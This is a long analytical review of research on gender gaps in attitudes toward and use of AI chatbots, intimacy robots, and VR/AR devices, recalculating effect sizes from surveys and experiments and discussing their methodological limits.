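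Whether women object specifically to machines as therapists is less clear. Participants who liked AI in general were much more accepting of the chatbot (a correlation of 0.44) and the avatar (0.47), but only slightly more accepting of teletherapy (0.17). Men's more favourable view of AI could therefore account for much of the gender gap in acceptance. The researchers adjusted for general attitudes when they compared clinicians, patients and the public, but not when they compared women and men.

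In Pew's February survey, 11% of women and 8% of men used ordinary chatbots for emotional support or advice. The gap is small but probably not due to chance, and it runs in the opposite direction from the one in the therapy study. Women tend to be more willing than men to seek help when they are distressed, which may explain why more of them turn to chatbots even though women on average have a lower opinion of chatbots as therapists.

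### Companion robots and sex robots

Some of the widest gender gaps in this literature are in attitudes to robots built for intimacy. In their review *Human–Robot Intimacy*, Bertoni, Klaes and Pilacinski (2024) identify gender as the main predictor of whether someone accepts sex robots, with men more positive than women. The gap is much smaller for robots that offer company without sex.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Friends, Lovers or Nothing* (Nordmo, Næss and colleagues, 2020). The researchers asked 163 women and 114 men, most of them students, to imagine the year 2035. Each participant read one of two descriptions, assigned at random. One described a lifelike sex robot that can't form a friendship or a romance. The other described a "platonic love robot", a bodiless voice in a small microphone and speaker that gets to know its owner and can form a romantic bond. Participants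 then rated three statements about whether such robots should exist, which gave a score from 3 to 21.

In the researchers' model, women rated the love robot about 1 point lower than men did and the sex robot about 5 points lower. Given the spread of the scores, the effect size (d) is roughly 0.2 for the love robot, which could be due to chance, and 1.0 for the sex robot. The gap was wider for the sex robot mostly because women liked it far less than the love robot. Men slightly preferred the sex robot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

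The descriptions were assigned at random, so the change in the gender gap must come from the robots rather than from differences between the people who read about them. But the robots differed in more than their purpose. The sex robot had a human body and was shown in a sexualised photograph, while the picture for the love robot showed a pair of earplugs. Women might have been just as unenthusiastic about a love robot with a human body.

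In *Otakuism and the Appeal of Sex Robots*, Appel, Marker and Mara (2019) randomly assigned 261 American online workers to read a description of a humanlike sex robot, a humanlike nursing robot or genetically modified food. Comparing the two robots helps separate reactions to a robot's purpose from reactions to its humanlike body. Women found all three eerier than men did, rated them lower and were less inclined to buy them.

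Their model implies that women's overall rating was about 1.4 points lower than men's for the sex robot, 0.9 for the nursing robot and 0.3 for the food, on a scale where answers typically varied by about 1.7 points. The gap was widest for the sex robot, as in the Norwegian-language experiment, but it was also substantial for the nursing robot. The size of the gap differed significantly only between the sex robot and the food (p = 0.044). The researchers say that women were especially negative about sex robots compared with nursing robots, but their own test doesn't support this (p = 0.35). With only 44 women and 43 men reading about the sex robot, the study was too small to determine whether the gap differs between the two robots.

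Women's dislike of sex robots may also come more from the thought of a partner using one than from the thought of using one themselves. Nordmo and colleagues asked participants to think of a committed relationship and imagine their partner owning the robot before they answered. Women expected to feel more jealous of a sex robot than of a love robot, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted from evolutionary psychology.

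*Investigating the differences between females perceive same-gender and heterogender sex robots*, which surveyed only women, fits this reading. Participants felt more threatened by female sex robots than by male ones, and 59% would consider having a male one. Bertoni and colleagues add that manufacturers mostly build sex robots that resemble women and sell them to heterosexual men. A woman asked about "sex robots" is therefore probably picturing a product designed for someone else, and the gap might be considerably narrower if researchers asked about robots designed for women.

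The love robot of 2020 was science fiction, but voice software that learns about its owner is now an ordinary product. Pew found in February 2026 that 4% of women and 4% of men use chatbots for companionship, which is consistent with the small gender gap in the experiment.

### Which roles widen the gap

The table puts these results on one scale. A positive d means men were more favourable to the machine, or used it more. The figures for robots come from small samples, so they are rough.

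| Role of the machine | What the researchers measured | d | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex robot | Attitude or overall rating | 0.8 to 1.0 | Appel and colleagues; Nordmo and colleagues |
| Nursing robot | Overall rating | 0.5 | Appel and colleagues |
| Driver | Wanting to ride | 0.46 | Pew Research Center |
| Therapist (avatar) | Acceptance | 0.44 | Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn |
| Diagnostician | Concern | 0.39 | Pew Research Center |
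| Therapist (chatbot) | Acceptance | 0.36 | Békés and Aafjes‐van Doorn |
| Love robot without a body | Attitude | 0.2 | Nordmo and colleagues |
| Source of information | Trust | 0.18 | NORC |
| Medical adviser (chatbot) | Use | 0.07 | Pew Research Center |
| Companion (chatbot) | Use | 0 | Pew Research Center |
| Emotional support (chatbot) | Use | −0.19 | Pew Research Center |

The gender gap tends to be wide when the machine has a body or takes over a job in which mistakes can injure someone, and narrow when it only supplies words that the user can ignore. The therapist chatbot only supplies words but still has a gap of 0.36, perhaps because the questionnaire presents it as an alternative to a human therapist.

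The bottom three rows measure use, though, while the others measure opinions, mostly about machines the respondents had never encountered. Some of the contrast between a driver and a medical adviser could therefore come from the kind of question rather than the role. The kind of question can't explain all of it, because NORC's question and the one about the love robot both asked for opinions and both produced small gender gaps. The evidence that sex robots widen the gap is the strongest, because it comes from a randomised comparison in which everyone answered the same questions. The evidence that chatbots remove the gap would be stronger if a survey asked the same people how much they trust a chatbot's medical advice and how much they would trust an AI system to diagnose them without a doctor.

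## Willingness to use AI and actual use

Women on average worry more about AI than men and trust it less. People who distrust AI may still use it every day, but most surveys find that women also use it less than men. Recent estimates of this gap range from zero to more than 50%, depending on whether researchers measure how many people ever use a chatbot, how many use one daily, or how much time they spend on it.

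*KI-Nutzung am Arbeitsplatz noch eher gering*, a press release from the economic research institute DIW Berlin, reports that women in Germany, like people with little education, show little interest in using AI at work in future. Few German employees used AI regularly at work in 2025, and young, highly educated men in digital jobs came into contact with it most.

The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes another German study, from 2026, in which women used AI less often and less intensively than men. A gap of 8% remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, professional context, skills and attitudes, so attitudes, at least as the study measured them, don't explain the whole difference. The most important factor was whether people expected AI to be of some practical benefit to them, which someone can expect while still thinking that AI is bad for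 the world.

### Two syntheses, and what "22%" means

*Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Cranney and colleagues, 2024) was the first large attempt to combine the evidence on use. It brought together 18 studies of more than 140,000 people and estimates of how many users of the popular AI platforms were women. Men used generative AI more than women in nearly all regions, sectors and occupations, and the gap remained even when researchers made access easier, as in experiments in Kenya. The paper appeared less than two years after ChatGPT's release, so it now mostly shows who took up the technology early.

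Three of its four authors, Katelyn Cranney, Solène Delecourt and Rembrand Koning, have since produced a much larger synthesis of 76 sources from more than 100 countries. Its main result, reported in *A 22% Gender Gap In AI Use That Is Barely Budging* (Ethier, 2026), is that among roughly 319,000 respondents, 47.8% of men and 39.3% of women used generative AI.

The gap is 8.5 percentage points. The "22%" in the headline comes from dividing one share by the other:

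47.8 ÷ 39.3 ≈ 1.22, so men were 22% more likely than women to use it.

39.3 ÷ 47.8 ≈ 0.82, so women were 18% less likely than men to use it.

It would be wrong to write that women are 22% less likely to use AI. Reports on the 2024 synthesis, such as eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds*, contain another 22% figure, but it refers to women's *odds* of using generative AI, which were 22% lower than men's. Based on the 2026 shares, women's odds were 29% lower. That doesn't mean the gap has grown, because the two syntheses draw on different collections of surveys.

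The gap has narrowed over time, but according to Ethier it has stayed at around 16% since early 2025. The 22% figure is an average that includes older surveys with wider gaps, so 16% better describes the current gap.

While use is growing, a stalled ratio can mean that there are more and more women who would use AI if women's rate of use matched men's. If 30% of women use AI and men are 16% more likely to, the gap is about 5 points. If 60% of women use it and the ratio is unchanged, the gap is almost 10 points. The stall could also come partly from the mix of surveys, since progress will seem to stop in a year when researchers publish more results from countries with wide gaps.

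### Trying a chatbot and using one daily

Pew Research Center's American figures suggest that the gap in trying chatbots has nearly gone.

| US adults who… | Men | Women | Gap | Men ÷ women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever used a chatbot (2024) | 39% | 28% | 11 points | 1.39 |
| Ever use a chatbot (2026) | 50% | 47% | 3 points | 1.06 |
| Use a chatbot daily (2026) | 27% | 20% | 7 points | 1.35 |

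The 2024 gap was probably real, since a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, the basis of *The gen AI gender gap*, found a similar one (50% of men and 37% of women). The 3-point gap in 2026 is about as large as the margin of error for the difference between women and men in that year's survey, so the true gap could be anywhere from zero to 6 points.

Pew changed its question between the two surveys, so the results are a bit less comparable than they look. In 2024 it asked people whether they had "ever used" a chatbot, and asked only those who had heard at least a little about chatbots. In 2026 it asked whether they ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would say yes to the first question but probably no to the second. If more men than women had done that, the new wording would shrink the gender gap without any change in behaviour. But the new wording should also lower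 the totals, and women's share rose by 19 points, so most of that rise must reflect a real increase in use.

The gap in daily use, however, is 7 points (27% of men against 20% of women), which is well outside the margin of error. In relative terms, it is nearly as wide as the gap in trying was two years earlier. Among chatbot users, about 54% of men (27 ÷ 50) and 43% of women (20 ÷ 47) use them every day. Occasional use is more common among women, at 27% of all women against 23% of all men.

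Men also use chatbots for somewhat more things. They are more likely than women to use them to search for information (45% against 39%), for fun (28% against 22%) and, among people with jobs, for tasks at work (40% against 35%). Women and men are about equally likely to use them for making images and for diet and fitness. The widest gap is in perceived benefit, with 35% of men and 25% of women saying that chatbots help their productivity. This difference could be a cause of women's less frequent use or a result of it, since people who rarely use a chatbot can't expect it to save them much time.

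NORC's November 2025 poll found a wider gap, of 9 points, in whether people use AI at all in their personal lives. But NORC asked about AI rather than chatbots, and its sample was much smaller than Pew's. A true gap of 4 or 5 points would be consistent with both surveys.

### The choice of product

ChatGPT is the one leading chatbot that women and men in the United States use equally, according to Pew Research Center.

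| Chatbot | Men who ever use it | Women who ever use it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 44% |
| Gemini | 29% | 20% |
| Copilot | 22% | 13% |
| Meta AI | 13% | 15% |
| Grok | 11% | 4% |
| Claude | 9% | 4% |
| Character.ai | 4% | 2% |

The shares add up to 132% for men and 102% for women. Dividing these totals by the percentage of each gender who use any chatbot gives about 2.6 brands per male user and 2.2 per female user. Men are ahead on most brands mainly because they try more of them. A researcher with only ChatGPT data would conclude that the gender gap had closed, while one with only Claude or Grok data would conclude that men were at least twice as likely as women to use AI.

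Cranney, Delecourt and Koning also looked at web traffic to the ten most-visited AI tools. Women spent less time in them, and the difference was growing for frontier products, as Ethier reports. This fits Pew's figures if the newest and most capable tools attract enthusiasts first. However, OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* points out that web traffic estimates depend on the panel of the company that makes them and miss AI built into other software.

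Gender gaps differ again when AI is built into other products. In Pew's survey, 63% of men and 57% of women read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Smartwatches, which Pew counts among the devices that use AI, are more popular with women (40% against 34% of men). Few people buy a watch because it contains AI, so this is very weak evidence of willingness to use the technology. But a survey that defined "using AI" broadly enough could find that more women than men use it.

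### Guessing gender from first names

The best-known evidence that the gap has closed worldwide comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that early users were mostly men and that the gap then narrowed dramatically. OpenAI estimates that as many as 80% of users were male in the first few weeks after release (Axios, *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing*, 2025). Among users whose names OpenAI could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025 (OpenAI, *How people are using ChatGPT*). It was still over half in early 2026 (OpenAI, *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026*, 2026).

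OpenAI does not ask its users for their gender, so the researchers had to infer it:

1. They look up a user's first name in lists that record how often women and men have each name. Chatterji and colleagues used the World Gender Name Dictionary and a list of popular names from the US Social Security Administration.
2. They label the name as feminine or masculine if nearly everyone who has it is of one gender. In the data that OpenAI now publishes, the threshold is 95%.
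3. They leave out everyone else, and divide the number of feminine names by the number of feminine and masculine names together.

The method has trouble with names that both women and men have, such as Taylor in the United States or Gurpreet in India. It also needs to know where the user comes from, because Andrea, for example, is usually a woman in the United States and a man in Italy, as the World Intellectual Property Organization's *Creating a World Gender Name Dictionary* (2021) explains. In Spain, 97.7% of people called Andrea are women, so the name passes a 95% test there, but applying the Spanish entry to Italians would misclassify many men as women. People can also sign up under a nickname or a false name, or share an account with their family.

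Still, these errors are unlikely to distort the results much. *An Open-Source Cultural Consensus Approach to Name-Based Gender Classification* (2022), which combined 36 sources of names from over 150 countries, concludes that the technique can be a reliable part of research. If OpenAI assigned the wrong gender to 3% of the names it labels, a true masculine share of 80% would appear as about 78%.

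The names that OpenAI leaves out are a more serious problem. Suppose that 30% of users have names it can't classify, and that 60% of those users are men. The true share of women would then be 0.7 × 52% + 0.3 × 40%, or about 48%, and men would still be slightly ahead. These numbers are invented but not extreme, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) drops a country from its comparison of countries only when at least half of the active users there have unclassifiable names. So we can't tell from the name data whether women or men are now the majority on ChatGPT. The data are much better evidence of the trend, because only a very large change in the unclassified names could produce a swing from 37% to 52%.

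OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that users with feminine names have also sent slightly more than half of all messages worldwide since the summer of 2025, which suggests that women who have signed up for ChatGPT actively use it. The gap in daily use in Pew's survey seems to conflict with this, but Pew asked about all chatbots, and American men use more of the others. OpenAI's figures also cover only personal plans, not the versions that companies and universities buy, and they exclude Codex, the company's tool for programmers. Some of men's extra use may well be in these excluded products.

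### What browsing records add

Surveys rely on people's memories, and data based on names cover only one company. The Shorenstein Center's study avoids both problems by comparing a survey with the National Internet Observatory's records of what people did on their computers.

In the survey, women were more likely than men to say they had never used AI, and less likely to use it regularly. The browsing records showed no statistically significant difference between women and men in whether they had ever used it. But among users, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI tools and women 2.9%. Men's share was 59% higher, a wider gap than in any of Pew's figures on frequency.

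The result on "ever" suggests that some women who say they have never used AI have used it. Someone who opened ChatGPT once, a year and a half ago, may have forgotten or may not think it counts. If light users are more often women, this underreporting will make the gap in a survey wider than the gap in behaviour. Men may also exaggerate their use, or the people in the browsing panel may differ from those in the survey. A small panel could also easily miss a gap of 3 or 4 points, so finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that there is none.

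The figures on time are shares of browsing time, so they don't show how many minutes men and women spend on AI. For a man who browses for ten hours a week, 4.6% is about 28 minutes. At 2.9%, a woman who browses for ten hours would spend about 17 minutes on AI, and would have to browse for almost 16 hours to match him. Women seem unlikely to browse that much more than men on a computer, but smaller differences in total browsing could widen or narrow the gap in minutes.

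A bigger weakness is that the records cover only desktop browsing. TV Technology's *Comscore's New AI Intelligence Report Shows Massive Growth for Claude* (2026) reports data from the measurement company Comscore showing that women are key drivers of the growth of AI on phones. If women do a larger share of their chatting on phones than men do, desktop records will exaggerate men's lead. The true gap in time spent could be much smaller than 59%, although men are also ahead on Pew's question about daily use, which doesn't depend on the device.

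### Countries and workplaces

The gender balance of ChatGPT users varies widely between countries. According to OpenAI, women lead by some of the widest margins in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia, and men do in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. In India, where OpenAI uses a separate list of Indian names, slightly under 60% of classifiable users have masculine names, though the gap narrowed over the past year. Women's global share of 52% is therefore compatible with a male majority in some very populous countries.

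Surveys also disagree about the size of the gender gap within the richer countries. OECD (2026) puts the gap in AI use across its member countries at 4.2 points, much smaller than the gaps between age groups (53.6 points) and levels of education (about 21 points). In Italy, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) found that women's odds of using generative AI were 60% lower than men's, equivalent to a standardised difference (d) of about 0.5. In Pew's 2026 survey, the difference in ever having used a chatbot was much smaller (d = 0.07).

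Gender gaps in the use of AI at work were wide in the early years. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), a study of frequent use in Britain, cites Danish research in which women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for their jobs. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) examined workers in 35 European countries in 2024 and found that women used generative AI less than men. The gap widened after controlling for education and experience, because women's qualifications should have put them ahead. The paper also cites newer research by Bick and colleagues that found much smaller gaps by late 2025, so it leaves open whether women in Europe only started later.

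### The results on one scale

Dividing men's figure by women's makes the main results easier to compare. A value of 1 means no gap.

| Evidence | What it counts | Men ÷ women |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, US, 2026 | Ever using Claude | about 2 |
| Shorenstein Center, US | Share of desktop browsing time, among users | 1.59 |
| OpenAI, India | ChatGPT users with classifiable names | about 1.4 |
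| Pew Research Center, US, 2026 | Using any chatbot daily | 1.35 |
| Ethier, worldwide, all years | Using generative AI | 1.22 |
| Ethier, worldwide, since early 2025 | Using generative AI | 1.16 |
| Pew Research Center, US, 2026 | Ever using any chatbot | 1.06 |
| Pew Research Center, US, 2026 | Ever using ChatGPT | 1.00 |
| OpenAI, worldwide, July 2025 | ChatGPT users with classifiable names | 0.92 |

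The synthesis and OpenAI's data seem to conflict most sharply, since the gap has stalled at 16% in the first and vanished in the second. If men are 16% more likely to use AI, and there are as many women as men, women should make up about 46% of users, but OpenAI counted 52%. These results can both be right, because several things could explain the 6-point difference. American women use ChatGPT as much as men do but lag on most other chatbots, the unclassified names could shift OpenAI's figure by several points, and the synthesis includes many surveys of particular countries and groups that may not resemble ChatGPT's users. The gap has roughly closed for ChatGPT use and nearly closed for trying chatbots in the United States, but it remains in how much Americans use them.

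### Use has changed and attitudes have not

American women's views of AI have barely changed, while their use of it has risen sharply. In Pew's surveys, 12% of women expected AI to be good for the country in 2024 and 11% expected it to be good for society in February 2026, compared with 22% of men both times. Over the same period, the gap between the shares of men and women who had tried chatbots fell from 11 points to 3.

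Many women use chatbots without expecting AI to be good for them on balance. In Pew's 2026 survey, 47% of women used chatbots, but only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on them personally. So at least 64% of the women who used chatbots did not expect a positive effect, even if everyone in that 17% was a user. Among men who used chatbots, the figure was at least 42%.

Women's use of AI rose, but the share of women with a positive view of it did not. This suggests that trying AI doesn't lead people to like it, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Women who started using chatbots may have come to like AI more while women who didn't came to like it less, and the two changes may have cancelled out. Interviewing the same women before and after they started using chatbots would show whether that happened.

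Women's reluctance may instead show in how often they use AI. The gap in daily use (d of about 0.22) is three times as large as the gap in ever using a chatbot, though only a little over half as large as the gap in expecting to benefit personally (0.38). Trying a chatbot is free and quick, and an employer, teacher or child may suggest it, so even a sceptic has little reason to refuse. Daily use takes more conviction, or a job in which AI is useful. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain why women are warier than men, because the gap in attitudes remains even though the gap in who has tried the technology has mostly closed.

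## Acceptance of and concern about virtual and mixed reality

American women are now about as likely as men to use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center. Trying a virtual reality (VR) headset or augmented reality (AR) glasses takes more commitment than trying a chatbot, because the device costs hundreds of dollars, sits on the face and can record what its wearer looks at. If women's doubts matter more when the commitment is greater, the gender gap should be wider for these devices than for chatbots.

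There is far less good evidence on virtual and mixed reality than on AI. Pew and NORC have asked probability samples of American adults about AI, but the academic studies of headsets and glasses recruited students, teachers or people who take surveys for a reward. Most of these studies asked about devices that few participants had worn. The gender differences they found are mostly in the same direction as those in the AI surveys, but their results can't be used to reliably estimate figures for women and men in general.

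### AI assistants in XR glasses

The German study by Bozkir and Kasneci used an experiment to measure attitudes to AI and immersive technology together. The researchers varied the kind of glasses (mixed reality or VR), whether the voice assistant obeyed fixed commands or used generative AI, and whether the speech data stayed on the glasses, went to the owner's own server or went to the provider's cloud. Each participant was randomly assigned one of the 12 resulting versions (2 × 2 × 3) to read.

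The Mixed Reality Concerns questionnaire, which participants completed after UTAUT2, was published by Christopher Katins and colleagues in 2024. It has nine statements, three for each scale:

- Security and privacy: worry that strangers will get into the system, that sensitive data will leak, or that someone will misuse personal information.
- Social implications: worry about confusing virtual with real behaviour, about harmful influence on one's own behaviour, and about seeming cut off from people nearby.
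- Trust: belief that only legitimate people can get in, that the system is secure, and that it protects the user's anonymity.

Men gave higher ratings than women on all seven acceptance scales and expressed less concern about security and privacy and about social implications. The researchers report no gender difference on trust.

| Scale | Average (1 to 5) | Who scored higher | Size of the gap (d) |
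|---|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness | 3.3 | Men | at least 0.24 |
| Expected ease of use | 3.8 | Men | at least 0.24 |
| Approval of people who matter | 2.5 | Men | at least 0.24 |
| Resources, knowledge and help | 3.6 | Men | at least 0.24 |
| Enjoyment | 4.0 | Men | at least 0.24 |
| Habit | 2.6 | Men | at least 0.16 |
| Intention to use | 2.8 | Men | at least 0.24 |
| Concern about security and privacy | 3.7 | Women | at least 0.24 |
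| Concern about social implications | 3.5 | Women | at least 0.24 |
| Trust | 2.7 | No reported difference | below 0.12 |

The last column is a calculation, because Bozkir and Kasneci give only p-values for gender. A p-value and the sizes of the two groups together set a limit on d. For most of the scales, p was below 0.0001, which requires a difference of at least 3.89 standard errors. With 491 women and 530 men, that means:

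d ≥ 3.89 × √(1/491 + 1/530) ≈ 0.24

The limits are approximate because the researchers also controlled for age, education, internet and AI use, and ownership of XR glasses. They are only lower limits, and a d of 0.6 would also produce a p-value below 0.0001, so the study shows that the gap is real among these participants but not how large it is.

If the gap were at the lower limit, men's average intention to use the glasses would be about 2.9 and women's about 2.7, so both groups would be slightly unwilling to use them. Average concern about security and privacy would be about 3.8 for women and 3.6 for men, so both groups would be worried.

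The result on trust is odd because the trust scale measures almost the same thing as the security and privacy scale. Women were more worried than men that strangers would get into the system, but apparently no less confident that only legitimate people could. One explanation is that women and men judge the system to be about equally secure, but a possible breach bothers women more. Chance could also explain the discrepancy, because a difference just short of significance is compatible with a true d of up to about 0.25. The gap in trust could therefore be as large as the smallest gap in concern compatible with the data.

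### What changed the answers and what did not

None of the three experimental features made a significant difference to acceptance or concern. The researchers had expected cloud processing to put people off, but participants who read about cloud processing averaged 3.76 on concern about security and privacy, compared with 3.64 for those whose data stayed on the glasses. That difference is about half the smallest gender gap consistent with the data.

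Bozkir and Kasneci suggest that people may have given up on controlling their data. A simpler explanation is that participants learned where the data went from a single sentence and could easily have forgotten it by the time they answered. The researchers used gender only as a background variable and do not report testing whether the gap between women and men differed between versions.

The 190 participants who had owned XR glasses were less accepting than the other participants on every scale except expected usefulness. Their enthusiasm may have worn off, since at least 94 of them were no longer using them. But they also scored lower on having the resources, knowledge and help to use the glasses, which is hard to explain in people who have owned a pair. If more men than women had owned XR glasses, which seems likely, ownership would have lowered men's average, and the gender gap would be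 slightly narrower without the adjustment for ownership.

The participants, whose average age was 31, were also unusually likely to use AI. About 97% had used generative AI and 82% were current users. Those who used it for more hours a day expected more from the glasses and trusted them more, so the German public would probably be less accepting than this sample.

It is harder to say how the gender gap would change. People knew from the invitation that the survey was about XR glasses, and the women who signed up may have been more interested in gadgets than other women. If this selection was stronger among women than among men, the gap is wider in the general public than in the study.

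### Glasses that track the eyes

Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, give enough detail to calculate the size of the gender gap. They surveyed 504 people in the United States and 511 in Germany about AR devices that track eye movements. Participants imagined an assistant app that used eye-movement data to infer one of 11 things about them, such as their stress level, identity or sexual preference. They rated their comfort with this from 1 to 5, once for AR glasses and once for a smartphone.

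Men were more comfortable than women with all 11 inferences. The average standardised difference, converted from the regression results, was about d = 0.2. The gap was widest for body mass index (0.36), followed by personal identity (0.27) and sexual preference (0.24), and narrowest for depression (0.14). Women may be less comfortable with inferences about body mass index because people comment on their weight more often, though the study didn't test this.

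These estimates are less precise than reported, because the regressions seem to treat each person's two answers, one about glasses and one about phones, as coming from different people. Correcting for this could widen the margins of error by up to 40%, which would make the smallest gaps only borderline significant. The overall pattern would probably remain, since it holds for all 11 inferences.

Participants were no less comfortable with glasses than with phones, so women's greater unease seems to be about what software can infer from their eyes rather than about wearing a computer on the face. This makes the study better evidence of a gender gap in privacy concerns than of one in attitudes to AR. Only participants' free-text comments differed clearly between the devices. In Germany, 8% mentioned their surroundings or bystanders when writing about glasses, compared with 3% when writing about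 phones.

Participants' comfort depended more on who received the data than on their own gender. Sharing the data with work contacts instead of leaving it on the device reduced comfort by 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations. Sending it to the app's cloud made no significant difference for 10 of the 11 inferences, which agrees with the later German study. People seem to object much more to other people seeing their data than to another computer storing it.

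The two studies' results for owners differ, however. In this one, people who had owned AR glasses were more comfortable than others with ten of the 11 inferences. Both results could be right, since being comfortable with data collection is different from intending to use a device, but they don't support a simple rule that experience makes people either warier or more accepting.

Bozkir and colleagues also report separate results for non-binary participants, which is rare in this literature. For several inferences, these participants were less comfortable than women. The difference was largest for software that infers gender, with a d of almost 0.7, but this result is based on only 19 people, so its size is very uncertain.

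### Medical students and VR

Several studies of VR acceptance come from medical schools, which use the technology to let students practise on virtual patients. Walter, Speidel and colleagues (2021), in *Skepticism towards advancing VR technology*, showed 318 medical students ten short videos of VR in obstetrics, five about teaching and five about a practical exam. The technology in each set ranged from ordinary headsets to systems that don't exist yet, such as one that examines students without a human examiner.

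Men were more accepting than women of the VR shown in all ten videos, but the difference was significant for only two, both about exams (d = 0.23 and 0.24). Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The consistent direction across the videos is also weaker evidence than it seems, because students who liked VR in one video tended to like it in the others.

A much wider gap appeared in how much students said they love working with computers, where men were ahead by a d of 0.67. Students who liked computers more also accepted VR more, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.37. A rough calculation shows what this implies. Multiplying the gap in liking computers by a typical correlation gives the gap in acceptance that it would produce on its own:

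0.67 × 0.3 ≈ 0.20

This is almost as large as the two significant gaps. If liking computers drives acceptance of VR, and does so equally for women and men, those who like computers equally would therefore accept VR about equally. Walter and colleagues didn't test this directly. Their sample is also weak. Most participants came from the University of Ulm, where only 7.7% of the students they emailed took part.

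*Virtual Reality for Emergency Medicine Training in Medical School* (Mahling, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2023) describes an emergency medicine course in Tübingen in which 129 of the 196 students went through four training cases and a resuscitation test in VR. Almost none had used VR before. Afterwards, 91% agreed that VR conveys complex issues quickly, and 72% thought it should replace practice on a mannequin.

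Women agreed less than men with four statements in favour of VR and found the simulation less intuitive. The p-values for the four statements lie between 0.002 and 0.005, which corresponds to a d of roughly 0.5 in a group of 77 women and 51 men. Because the group is so small, the true gaps could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Women scored about one percentage point higher than men on the test, with a margin of error of about 6 points, so poorer results don't explain why they were less enthusiastic. Having no experience with VR doesn't explain it either, because everyone had just used the headset. But Mahling and colleagues asked for opinions only after the session, so the gap could have been even wider beforehand. Large majorities of the whole group were in favour, and the gap was mostly between more and less enthusiastic support, so it would be misleading to call these women sceptical.

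### AR in the classroom and in public

A study of anatomy lessons shows that researchers could easily mistake a gender gap in something else for a gap in attitudes to AR. In *A Large-Scale Feasibility and Ethnography Study of Screen-based AR*, Barmaki, Kim and colleagues (2023) observed 236 premedical students as they worked in pairs to find muscles and paint them on each other's arms and legs. Pairs used a textbook, a tablet with 3D models, or a large screen that acted as a mirror and overlaid virtual muscles on the student's body.

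Men were more positive than women on five of nine measures. They enjoyed the lesson more (d of about 0.4), found the muscles more easily, felt that they had learned more, were more motivated to learn anatomy, and were more willing to recommend the tool to friends. The researchers found no sign that the gap depended on whether people used AR or the textbook, so it probably came from the lesson and is not good evidence that women like AR less.

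Barmaki and colleagues suspect that the body painting contributed to the gender difference. Some women wrote that they disliked having paint on their skin, though one of them said she loved the program. The virtual bodies were also all male, which may have made the muscles easier for men to find on themselves. The groups were too small to rule out a modest difference between the tools, but most studies of VR and AR have no textbook group, so they can't separate dislike of the device from dislike of the task.

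Evidence on using AR in front of other people is weaker still. Kojić, Vergari and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Interactivity in Shaping User Experience and Social Acceptability*, asked 11 men and 9 women to try two phone apps, one that places virtual furniture in a room and one that has the user turn around to find places of interest in a city. The researchers conclude that women worried more about being visible to others.

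Their results barely support that conclusion, though it is plausible that women feel more exposed when they use AR in public. Women agreed significantly more than men that it would be *interesting* if others could see what the user sees in the app, which sounds more like curiosity than embarrassment. The only other significant difference in social comfort was that men worried slightly more about bumping into things while using the furniture app. With 20 participants and many questions, chance could easily produce both results.

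### Studies that found no gap

In *Are teachers ready to immerse?*, Boel, Rotsaert and colleagues (2023) found no effect of gender on whether 379 secondary-school teachers in Flanders intended to use VR in their lessons. The teachers, 235 women and 144 men, watched a video with 20 examples of VR in education and then answered questions based on UTAUT2. In the researchers' model, men's intention was 0.02 points lower than women's on a seven-point scale. Gender also did not significantly change how strongly practical support, expected enjoyment or a taste for new technology affected intention.

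The result seems to contradict the German study, where men's intention was clearly higher, because the two studies made different statistical comparisons. Boel and colleagues compared women and men who gave the same answers on usefulness, enjoyment, support and liking for new technology. Bozkir and Kasneci did not hold these answers constant, and men in their study scored higher on most of them.

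In the Flemish model, each extra point on the scale for liking new technology goes with 0.32 to 0.35 extra points of intention to use VR. If male teachers averaged half a point higher than female teachers on that scale, their intention would be almost 0.2 points higher, yet the estimate for gender itself could still be zero. The null result therefore shows that women who see the same merits in VR as men are just as willing to use it, but it leaves open whether women do see the same merits.

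A larger survey in Dubai more clearly showed no gender gap. Aymerich-Franch, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of cybernetic avatars in the service sector*, asked 503 women and 498 men to imagine an ideal society for the city, and then asked whether customers there would get help from avatars, which partly run themselves and partly have a human operator. Women and men were equally accepting of digital avatars on screens or in VR. In a randomly chosen pair of one woman and one man from the survey, either was about equally likely to be the more accepting.

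In the Dubai survey, men were slightly more accepting of avatars with a robot body. A randomly chosen man was more accepting than a randomly chosen woman about 55% of the time, counting ties as half (d of about 0.16). This fits attitudes to AI, where the gender gap tends to be wider for machines with bodies. But the survey is only indirect evidence about VR, because the question combined VR with ordinary screens, and a person can approve of virtual shop assistants without wanting to wear a headset.

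The sample was also unusually favourable to technology: 85% of participants viewed robots positively. The researchers recruited about equal numbers from six groups of nationalities, so the results don't represent the population of Dubai or of any single country. Still, with about 500 women and 500 men, the survey would probably have detected a d of 0.2, so it is stronger evidence of no gap than a study of 20 or 200 people would be.

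### Who owns smart glasses and who wants them

Ownership figures don't rely on people judging devices they have never used. According to *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026), from the website Security.org, about 5% of US adults own smart glasses with a built-in camera. Men are more likely to own them, and women are more likely to have privacy concerns about them.

YouGov found a similar imbalance among potential buyers. It reports that 5% of US adults are considering buying smart glasses in the next 12 months, and 65% of them are men. If half of US adults are women, about 6.5% of men and 3.5% of women are considering buying them. Men are then almost twice as likely to be doing so, but the gap is only 3 percentage points because few people of either sex are considering a purchase.

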